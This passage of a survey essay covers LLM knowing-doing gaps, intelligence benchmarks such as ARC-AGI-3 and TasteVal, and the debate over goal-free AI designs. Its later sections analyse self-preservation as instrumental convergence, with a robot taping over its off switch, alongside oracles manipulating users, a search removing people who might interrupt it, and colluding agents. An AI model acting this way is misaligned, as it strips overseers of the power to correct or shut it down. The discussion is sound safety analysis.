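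These results suggest that the information was only loosely connected to the answers, though the methods were crude. The direction of the strongest push was only moderately similar to the one that separated hazardous cases from harmless ones, so a better-aimed change might have corrected more answers.

### Knowledge that appears only on request

A model that gives the right answer when asked provides better evidence of knowledge than a probe does. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) collects science questions that have no valid answer. One describes a deck that contained 543 cards. Jake holds 561 club cards from it and returns 111, and the question asks how many cards the deck now has. GPT-4 answered 93, which is 543 − 561 + 111. But when asked whether the question had a problem, it objected that Jake couldn't hold more cards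 than the deck contained.

The researchers asked each model 1,000 such questions in three ways. The table shows the percentage of flaws each model pointed out, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Model | Just asked to answer | Told to mention any problem that prevented an answer | Asked whether the question had a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 49 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 40 | 95 |
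| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 25 | 91 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10 | 28 | 75 |

Every question in the test was flawed, so a model that always reported a problem would have scored 100% in the last column. Those scores may overstate how well the models could tell good questions from bad ones. Still, when the researchers compared 646 pairs of GPT-4's answers, they found recurring reasons why it had missed a flaw it could identify when asked. In about 35% of the pairs it had gone straight to the arithmetic, and in about 25% it had answered the part of the question that made sense.

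GPT-4 was much like Ryle's poor chess player, who knows the right maxim but doesn't think of it during the game. The direct question led GPT-4 to retrieve the relevant knowledge. Ahn and colleagues got a similar effect without a prompt by training a model to decide whether to check a question before answering it. Much of that training used the model's own judgements, so the model could improve by making better use of knowledge it already had.

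### Small models and frontier models

Most of these models are old or small. Gemma2 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and today's frontier models are far more capable. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026 on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. The reasoning contained the right next step but the final answer gave a different one in 3% to 9% of the decisions, depending on the model.

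The studies differ in what they count as knowing and as failing to act:

| Study | Model | Evidence of knowing | Failure to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmied and colleagues | Gemma2 27B | Correct calculation in 90% of decisions | Greedy choice in 64% of those |
| Ahn and colleagues | GPT-4 | Identified 88% of flaws when asked | Mentioned 35% when just answering |
| Basu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe score of 98.2% | Reported 45.1% of hazards |
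| Yufeng Wang | Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner | Stated the inputs and the rule | Contradicted them in 11.3% and 3.1% of decisions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nine frontier models | Right next step in the reasoning | Different final answer in 3% to 9% of decisions |

The newer models have lower figures, but no study gave old and new models the same test, and the percentages have different denominators. The 64% for Gemma2 is a share of the cases in which the model had reasoned correctly, whereas the 3% to 9% is a share of all decisions, including those where the model's reasoning never contained the right step. If a frontier model's reasoning contained the right step in half of its decisions, and it failed to choose that step in 9% of all decisions, it would have ignored the right step in 18% of the cases where its reasoning contained it. However, a model that considers several treatments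 may mention the right one without settling on it, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

Missing knowledge was probably the bigger problem for the frontier models. For 42% of the questions, none of the nine gave the correct answer. Many of those failures were in choosing which part of the treatment guidelines to follow. In the questions based on published cases, the "correct" answer was also what the patient's doctors had done, which other doctors might not have recommended.

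*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) suggests that frontier models can describe a procedure fluently and still get parts of it wrong. The benchmark tests whether models can reconstruct how famous investors make decisions. Warren Buffett, for example, first asks whether he understands a business, and he has said that he doesn't understand pharmaceuticals. A model applying his method to a drug company should reject the company before looking at its price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 overall on questions about such procedures, but frontier models scored about 0.77 when the researchers checked each step, and 0.57 to 0.62 on new scenarios. Chen and Qu call these figures preliminary. The failures are gaps in what the models know about a procedure, so they shouldn't count as failures to act on knowledge.

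Even among older models, the gap doesn't depend on size alone. The larger Gemma2 model mostly avoided copying the most common action but was still greedy. DeepSeek-Reasoner contradicted its own rule less often than Haiku, possibly because it was trained to reason, but the two models differ in many other ways. The gap seems to be smaller in recent models, but the evidence isn't enough to tell how much smaller or why.

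### One gap or several failures

Researchers use "knowing-doing gap" for failures at different points between evidence and action. A model may, for instance, draw the wrong conclusion from its evidence. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game in which a scorekeeper reports the result of each button press and may have started to lie. A verified record of one round settles whether the scorekeeper is honest, because a scorekeeper that starts lying lies in every later round. Qwen2.5-72B caught every liar, but it called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed.

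When nothing had changed and the prompt stated this outright, the model gave the right verdict every time, so it could understand the prompt and the question. It had to answer with a single letter, and might have done better if it could have written out its reasoning first. Either way, it had the evidence but hadn't drawn the conclusion, so it didn't yet know what it failed to act on.

GPT-4's failure on the club cards was different, because the model could identify the flaw but didn't check for it. In the button and poker games, the text already contained the relevant numbers and the rule, and the models drew conclusions that contradicted them. The phrase "knowing without doing" most naturally suggests announcing one action and then taking another, which happened in under 2% of the poker decisions.

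Some researchers use the phrase "knowing-doing gap" without measuring one. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to small agents that search scientific papers for answers. These agents sometimes repeat a search after noting that the answer is probably in another section, or keep searching when they already have enough evidence. The researchers assume that a knowing-doing gap is the cause and train the agents to draft a plan first. This made the agents more efficient, but a plan could help for other reasons, such as by helping the agent keep track of what it has already tried.

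If the failures had a single cause, one remedy should work in most cases. A firm instruction to follow the rule halved Haiku's contradictions at poker. But when Schmied and colleagues tried firm instructions, including a hint that buttons with infinite values are always better, Gemma2 27B stayed about as greedy as before. The two studies used different models and different games, so the results don't prove that the failures have different causes. Testing one model on both games, with and without the instruction, would be an easy way to check.

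## Which kind of knowledge definitions and tests of general intelligence measure

GPT-4 often missed the flaw in a question unless asked to look for one. How much this counts against its general intelligence depends on the definition. Some definitions count what a system knows, while others count only what it achieves or how quickly it learns.

### Success at goals in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

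Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which the formula describes only by how likely it is to take each action after any given history.
- μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. The rewards stand in for a goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
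- Σ means summing over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects this weighting.

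IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that keeps a table of average rewards and usually takes the action with the highest average, much like the stored-value robot. An agent that looks two steps ahead does better still. In one of their examples, resting at the bottom of a playground slide brings a small reward. Climbing brings nothing, but sliding down on the next step brings 16 times the reward for resting.

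An agent gets no credit for planning itself, though. Critics objected that a gigantic look-up table could get a high score, and Legg and Hutter replied that they don't care how an agent succeeds. Knowing facts also counts only through the rewards it brings, so the fact robot would get whatever reward comes from standing still. Some environments are quizzes, but a quiz about Italian cities would have a tiny weight because it would take a long program to describe.

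No program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

### Skill in relation to the information it took

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have been good at learning. In the case of a chess program, the intelligence may have been its programmers'. Chollet therefore scores each task roughly as follows, then averages over tasks according to their value:

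skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the share of a good solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that can't be derived from the system's starting state and the simplest program that does well in training.

In a made-up example, three robots learn to open a new kind of door equally well, so each has a skill of 1.

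| Robot | Difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.25 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mostly preprogrammed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Someone who watched only the finished robots open doors couldn't tell them apart.

On this definition, starting with relevant facts lowers a system's score. But Chollet also gives an example in which storing facts helps a system learn, which is a good argument for declarative knowledge. A learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above 0", but it mislabels the next number, −0.1, which is "true". A learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Keeping the examples takes more space than keeping the rule, and seems pointless until the new number appears.

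In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. That doubt seems reasonable, because an experienced doctor who has become slow to learn may still handle most cases better than a quick student. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

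### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, each weighted at 10%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
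| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

All three kinds of knowledge contribute to the total score, but not equally. General knowledge is declarative, while reading and writing combine facts with skills. Planning, which is working out the means to a goal, is only one of five abilities under reasoning, so it makes up a small part of the score.

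GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage makes it somewhat like H.M., because it could use what it had learned in training but couldn't store anything new long-term. Equal weighting can hide how serious this is, because a system with full marks for everything else would score 90% even if it had to relearn its job every day.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the scores from the original definition. These scores provide little information about today's models, which are far more capable.

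### Tests that ask questions

Question-and-answer tests mainly measure declarative knowledge. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, one such test, AA-Omniscience, which covers many technical fields, adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for false ones and gives zero for declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and right and wrong answers carry equal weight. If one model guesses wrongly on the other 40, it scores 20. If the other declines to answer them, it scores 60. The test therefore also measures whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

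Humanity's Last Exam has harder questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers rejected any question that a leading AI model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This is partly why GPT-4o scored only 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025. Many of the questions are mathematical, so a model may need a method as well as facts.

Neither test shows whether a model would act on what it knows, and a model with a knowing-doing gap could score well on both.

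### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of original video games on a grid of coloured cells. Players can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Players have to explore, build a model of how the game works, identify the goal and plan how to reach it. They must acquire nearly all their instrumental knowledge of the game while playing.

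The foundation also says that the games test whether an agent can set goals from its "own intrinsic drive". This overstates what they test, because the prompt gives the model the goal of winning, although the model still has to work out what counts as winning.

The score for each level is the ratio of a good human player's action count to the agent's, squared. If the human took 10 actions and the agent 20, the agent scores (10/20)², or 25%. Only actions count, so thinking time does not affect the score. In Chollet's terms, the score penalises experience gained during the game but not prior knowledge. The foundation tries to limit the value of prior knowledge by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them unlike the public ones.

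At least two of the ten people who tried each game solved all of it. In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

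The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the 100% score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the other two November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and manages what it remembers. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly at the benchmark's games. Its score tripled when OpenAI changed the harness to let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense the record when it grew long. The scores therefore depend heavily on memory as well as on abstract reasoning, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing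 GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games isolate.

Constantin's title credits Astra's score to the harness rather than the model. If the harness only helped Astra remember, that credit is unfair, because better memory can't supply the rules of an unfamiliar game. That reasoning doesn't apply to a harness that contains strategies. The ARC Prize Foundation found that one harness, built with a few of the public games in mind, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another.

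Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's description of the notes the model made while playing games. In one game it recorded the positions and lengths of the moving parts, and which controls produced which changes. These notes were declarative in form, but Astra used them as instrumental knowledge, much as the planning robot used its probabilities. Marcus was impressed but suspected the model would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

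### Choosing experiments without running them

An ARC-AGI-3 player chooses each action and carries it out by pressing a key, which takes no skill. In research, carrying out an experiment can be as hard as choosing it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two tasks. The model under test, the Researcher, designs experiments to solve a given problem in AI research and interprets the results. A second model, the Coder, writes and runs all the code and is the same for every Researcher.

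One sample task, which isn't in the final test, is to choose training text in nine languages for a small language model. In an example exchange, the Researcher first asks for an equal amount of unfiltered text in each language. This gives it a baseline, so it can tell whether a more careful selection helps.

The main measure is how much computing time the Researcher needs. If the best human expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks and got 2.3 across the other seven, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4 got 0.03. The human experts worked with the same Coder, so a difference in programming skill can't explain these results.

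Splitting the work between two agents doesn't seem to have lowered the models' scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 as a Researcher and 0.80 when it did the whole job alone, a difference well within the margin of error. This doesn't show that choosing experiments and carrying them out are the same ability, because Opus 4.8 did both jobs in both conditions.

*CodeTaste* tests how well coding agents refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Agents did reasonably well when detailed instructions specified the changes, but much worse when they were told only which part of the code needed work and had to choose the changes themselves. However, the test compares their choices with those of human developers, and a different choice may sometimes be just as good.

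Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the next score would equal the last one and the lowest error that random variation allows. Opus 5.5 could still choose experiments better than the experts because choosing well, like picking the better of two buttons, doesn't require exact predictions.

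Choosing was harder when the goal was less clear. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions and found that none contained a newly invented component. They worry that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas. But none of the human experts' solutions contained a newly invented component either, so the tasks may not have needed any.

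### What one score predicts about another

People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, but this pattern is less reliable for machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, and GPT-5.6 Sol could prove theorems but struggled with puzzle games.

Even two tests of research judgement can give different results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures agreement with people's opinions by showing models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing. TasteVal measures how well the experiments a model chooses work out. On seven of its tasks, the slightly newer Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, though the margin of error was too wide to be sure that it had beaten the experts.

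Scores on different tests tend to rise together across successive models. Jaffe and Sherburn found that TasteVal results closely followed an index of general capability, so a new language model that does well on other tests will probably choose experiments well too. But developers have been improving many abilities at once, and the pattern may not hold for a system built differently. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, did not predict its other abilities.

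### A large stock of skills or the ability to form new ones

A high score can't prove that a system forms new skills, because a large enough stock of old ones could produce the same answers. Earlier ARC tests, which consisted of visual puzzles, had this problem. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' numerical colour codes without having been told them, which suggests that it had seen many such puzzles in training. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the correct solutions, which adds skill in the way Chollet warned about.

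For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation checks whether one program can solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. This check makes it harder to prepare for the private games, but developers can still build systems for this type of game. According to Faisal, the team Tufa Labs scored 72.56% in a 2026 competition, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard setup, though the competition uses a different set of private games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

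In a stronger test, the experimenter would let a model master a game, change one rule without warning, and count how many actions the model took to recover. Testing the model on the game again a week later would show whether it had kept the new skill.

A model with many learned skills might handle some of these changes too. But if the experimenter can make any combination of ten changes, a single game has 1,024 versions. The more versions a model handles, the less likely it is to have learned each one in advance.

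## The debate over building knowledge without goals

In both ARC-AGI-3 and TasteVal, people supply the goal, either winning or solving a research problem, and the model has to find the means. Some researchers want to build all advanced AI this way, so that a system would know how to achieve almost any goal without having goals of its own. They worry that a very capable system with its own goals would be dangerous, even if those goals looked harmless.

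### Why goals look dangerous

The worry rests on two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent with any level of skill at finding means can have almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* holds that the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for many different goals. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduces short statements of both by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could turn people's atoms into paperclips even though it doesn't hate people.

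The courier and guard robots are a small example of orthogonality, since they agree on every fact about the door but choose opposite buttons. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that most advanced systems will have strange goals. It has minor exceptions, such as a system that wants to be stupid, which wouldn't stay intelligent for long. It also conflicts with one form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who understands that an act is wrong is motivated to avoid it. If that view were correct, a sufficiently intelligent system might have to be good. Caplan found parts of Yudkowsky's statement too full of jargon to judge, but agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

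A little arithmetic shows how convergence works. Suppose the courier robot expects a value of 8 from fetching the parcel, but there is a one in four chance that a caretaker will switch it off on the way. Its prospects are then worth 0.75 × 8 = 6. If it can tape over its off switch at a cost of 1, its prospects rise to 8 − 1 = 7, so it uses the tape. Nothing in this sum depends on parcels. For any goal with an expected value of V, taping the switch pays if:

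V − 1 > 0.75 × V, which means V > 4

A robot that wanted to water plants or guard a door would reach the same conclusion if its goal was worth more than 4. But the calculation assumes that the robot knows about the switch, considers tampering with it, and attaches no value to leaving it alone. Convergence is therefore a tendency that designers might be able to counteract.

### Four designs that leave the goals to people

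In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but he did not think it was trying to maximise any quantity. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, quotes his definitions, in which both kinds of system calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then performs the action, whereas a tool shows the user the result, along with likely side effects and alternatives. If someone asked a tool how to prevent human suffering, it might list a plan to kill everyone and a plan to cure all diseases, and the user could pick the second.

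A planning robot with a screen instead of an arm would be a tool in this sense. It would display 8 for red, 1 for blue and 0 for staying put, then wait. It would still have its facts about the door, its knowledge of what each button does and its procedure for doing the sums. The user would supply the goal and press the button.

An *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. Some designs still give it a goal, which is to answer correctly. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarises concerns, raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, that such an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions or change the world to make it more predictable. For example, an oracle asked whether a door would be open at noon could answer no, then persuade someone to weld it shut.

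In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) objects that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single mind pursuing its own aims. He proposes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, including developing new services. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, without any of them having such an agent's goals. A service may still know a great deal. Translating well takes wide knowledge of the world, for example, but the task ends once the text is translated. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, a service may also act, though its goals are small and come from whoever orders the work.

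The most detailed proposal is "Scientist AI", a two-part system described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, the system is meant to average their predictions rather than rely on the more reassuring theory alone.

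Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence, very little ability to act and no goal-directedness. A classifier that learns to match the frequencies in its data has no preference between outcomes. By this definition, though, even a small bias in training, such as counting errors about cats twice as heavily as errors about dogs, gives it the beginning of a goal.

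| Design | Knowledge it keeps | Where goals enter |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Facts, effects of actions, planning procedures | The user sets the goal and carries out the plan |
| Oracle | Facts, and effects of actions if someone asks | The user's question, and in some designs a goal of answering correctly |
| AI services | Whatever each task needs, including skills for acting | Each order sets a bounded task |
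| Scientist AI | Theories of the world, including of agents and their plans | The people or programs that question it |

### A short loop makes an agent

All four designs face an objection that has nothing to do with hidden motives:

1. A useful system must be able to answer the question "Which action would most probably bring about X?" for many different values of X.
2. To answer, it needs information about which actions bring about which outcomes. This is the content of instrumental knowledge.
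3. Someone can write a program that asks the question, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again.
4. The system and the program together choose means to X and try something else when the means fail, so together they are an agent.

The program in step 3 could be a dozen lines long. Karnofsky saw it as an advantage that programmers can separate calculation from execution, but that separation also makes it easy to recombine them, as developers already do with language models. Bengio and colleagues concede that their own design, Scientist AI, could be turned into an agent this way, and that a user could do this unintentionally. They propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check each answer for danger, but say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

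The objection is sound, so none of these designs can stop a determined person from building an agent. But it doesn't show that the system had a goal before anyone added the loop. Dreier's regress gives reason to think that knowing a means is different from being moved to take it, and here a separate program turns the knowledge into action. An operator can read and delete the line that specifies X, but there may be no such line when a system has picked up a goal during training.

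### Choices inside the tool

Yudkowsky's own reply to Karnofsky in 2012 was mostly about the tool itself, before anyone adds a loop. Google Maps can draw a route on a map, but a plan for curing a disease might depend on millions of steps that no doctor could check. The system would need a criterion for deciding what to tell the user. If it chose whatever explanation led to the best outcome, that explanation might be false. Choosing whatever made the user's beliefs most accurate might instead favour self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a patient who hears that nothing can be done may refuse treatment and die.

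No computer can check every possible plan, so a powerful tool would also have to plan its own search. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom imagines a search that begins by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt it. A person could reject that plan if the software recommended it. The danger is that the software might carry it out to help find its recommendation. The search process would need some way of affecting the outside world to do this, which a designer can restrict but may find hard to rule out.

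These problems arise when a system selects its outputs for their effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method meant to remove that kind of selection. The proposed system trains on a fixed dataset, and the current round of training uses no feedback about what happened after the system gave an answer. The paper calls this *consequence-invariance*. Developers also can't choose between two versions of the system by checking which one made better predictions after release, because that would favour a version that made its predictions come true.

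The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. If asked whether publishing a poll would change an election, for example, it should estimate the probability, but it should have no preference about who wins.

The other part of the design deals with goals that a system might absorb from human writing. A language model that learns to continue people's sentences also learns to continue their threats, boasts and pleas. The 2026 design records "I must not be switched off" as "someone wrote 'I must not be switched off'", with the source and date, and the predictor must explain why someone wrote it. Bengio and colleagues also require the predictor to assess whether each reported claim is true, so that people can ask it about the world as well as about what people say.

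### What the safety proof covers

The paper's main theorem puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the start of training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

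They argue that R is tiny because the harms in question would require a predictor to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in ways that fit together, and few predictors would do this by chance. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the results of its answers, so it does not directly favor dangerous predictors.

The inequality is unsurprising given the definitions of C and R, so the safety case depends on how large they are. Nobody has measured either for a frontier-sized system. C could be large if dangerous predictors share some feature that training favours for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing predictors that do equally well in training and seeing whether features visible to the training process predict which ones are dangerous.

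The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. The paper also specifies what the step for labeling claims with their sources must achieve, but gives no finished method for it. So as of 2026, the proposal is a partly formal design, and its hardest engineering has yet to be done.

Be Giant's November 2026 feature *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing the design, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. It describes the system as still under construction. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The system may first be used to check other systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor would estimate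 the patch's likely consequences, and separate controls would help decide whether it goes ahead.

### Would agents win anyway?

Even a safe tool won't help much if everyone prefers agents. Gwern expects that they will, partly because agents are faster. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, making the machine infinitely fast only doubles the speed of the whole process. Removing the person removes that limit. People also want a task done more than they want advice on how to do it.

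Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided that it learns when acting doesn't help. An agent can also collect the data it needs. Random movements of a robot arm might never include a successful grip, and a tool trained on recordings of them would then have no successful grip to learn from. An agent can try a movement, keep what nearly worked and try again. The Go program AlphaGo first learned by predicting human players' moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

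Gwern's commercial argument has held up well. By 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, as Bengio and colleagues observed with regret. The argument about learning is less decisive because Gwern counts so many things as actions. A network that selects which part of a picture to examine is making a choice, but it needn't have preferences about the world outside the picture. A system could therefore get much of the benefit Gwern describes without the kind of goals that worry people. A pure predictor seems most likely to fall behind in gathering new data, which is harder to do without acting.

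Bengio and colleagues answer that a human scientist, or a program that people can inspect, could act in the predictor's place by running the experiments its estimates suggest. The results could then join the data for the next round of training. They leave the design of such an agent for later work. This approach would probably be slower than letting the system learn from its own actions as it goes, but how much slower is unknown.

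Drexler's services avoid part of the problem because they can act and learn within their tasks. Bounded tasks also give an agent less reason to tamper with its off switch. A delivery worth only 3 to the courier robot wouldn't justify losing 1 by using the tape. But if a more capable robot could disable the switch and lose only 0.1, tampering would be worthwhile for any goal worth more than 0.4. Small goals are therefore safer than large ones, but a designer can't rely on smallness alone as systems become more capable. Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow agents might collude.

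### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the standard argument that AI might destroy humanity has a flaw that doesn't depend on how the AI is designed. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), they set out the argument in two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Together these are supposed to show that a superintelligent system might pursue a goal that destroys humanity.

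Müller and Cannon say that the first premise needs *general* intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second premise is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of finding means to a goal that is already fixed. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and if the meaning stays the same, they argue, at least one premise is false.

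The natural reply is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. A chess program can beat people without evaluating whether winning matters. To escape human control, a system would need to be good at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, and none of these obviously requires doubts about its own goals. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is instrumental in this way.

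Müller and Cannon could respond that a system unable to question its goals would be too rigid to outwit people outside a game. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which abilities develop together, and it would need to be tested. The ability to question a goal also does not guarantee a better one. A system that asks whether paperclips are worth making needs a standard to judge by, and if that standard is the number of paperclips produced, the system will keep its goal.

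Their objection succeeds against anyone who treats the two premises as a complete proof. It doesn't show that advanced AI would be safe, and they accept that a purely instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### LeCun's design keeps the goals and separates them

Yann LeCun proposed a different approach in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His system has a world model that predicts the results of actions, a cost module that scores those results, and an actor that looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The system performs the first step or two, observes the result, and plans again. The designers fix one part of the cost module, which acts like a built-in sense of pain or hunger. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.

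This design is a much larger version of the planning robot, and belief-desire-intention agents make a similar division. Because the goal is in a component that engineers can identify, they could give the courier the guard's cost module without retraining the courier's world model. They could also remove the cost module, which would leave the actor with nothing to minimise and the world model as something close to a tool.

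But LeCun wants an autonomous agent, so the separation is meant to make goals easier to design, not to remove them. If being switched off leads to a higher predicted cost, the actor will have the same reason as the courier to reach for the tape, unless the designers have also assigned a high cost to tampering. The critic could also learn to predict costs incorrectly. LeCun expects the system to turn plans it uses often into quick reactions, much as Anderson's learners compile facts into rules. These reactions run without the cost module, so changing the goal might not change the behaviour straight away.

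### Which parts of the dispute can evidence settle?

Some of these claims need only careful definitions, such as the claims that a system can hold information about means without having a goal and that adding a loop can turn such a system into an agent. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't count against either claim, because it shows that competence at goals requires information about the world, not that having this information requires competence at goals.

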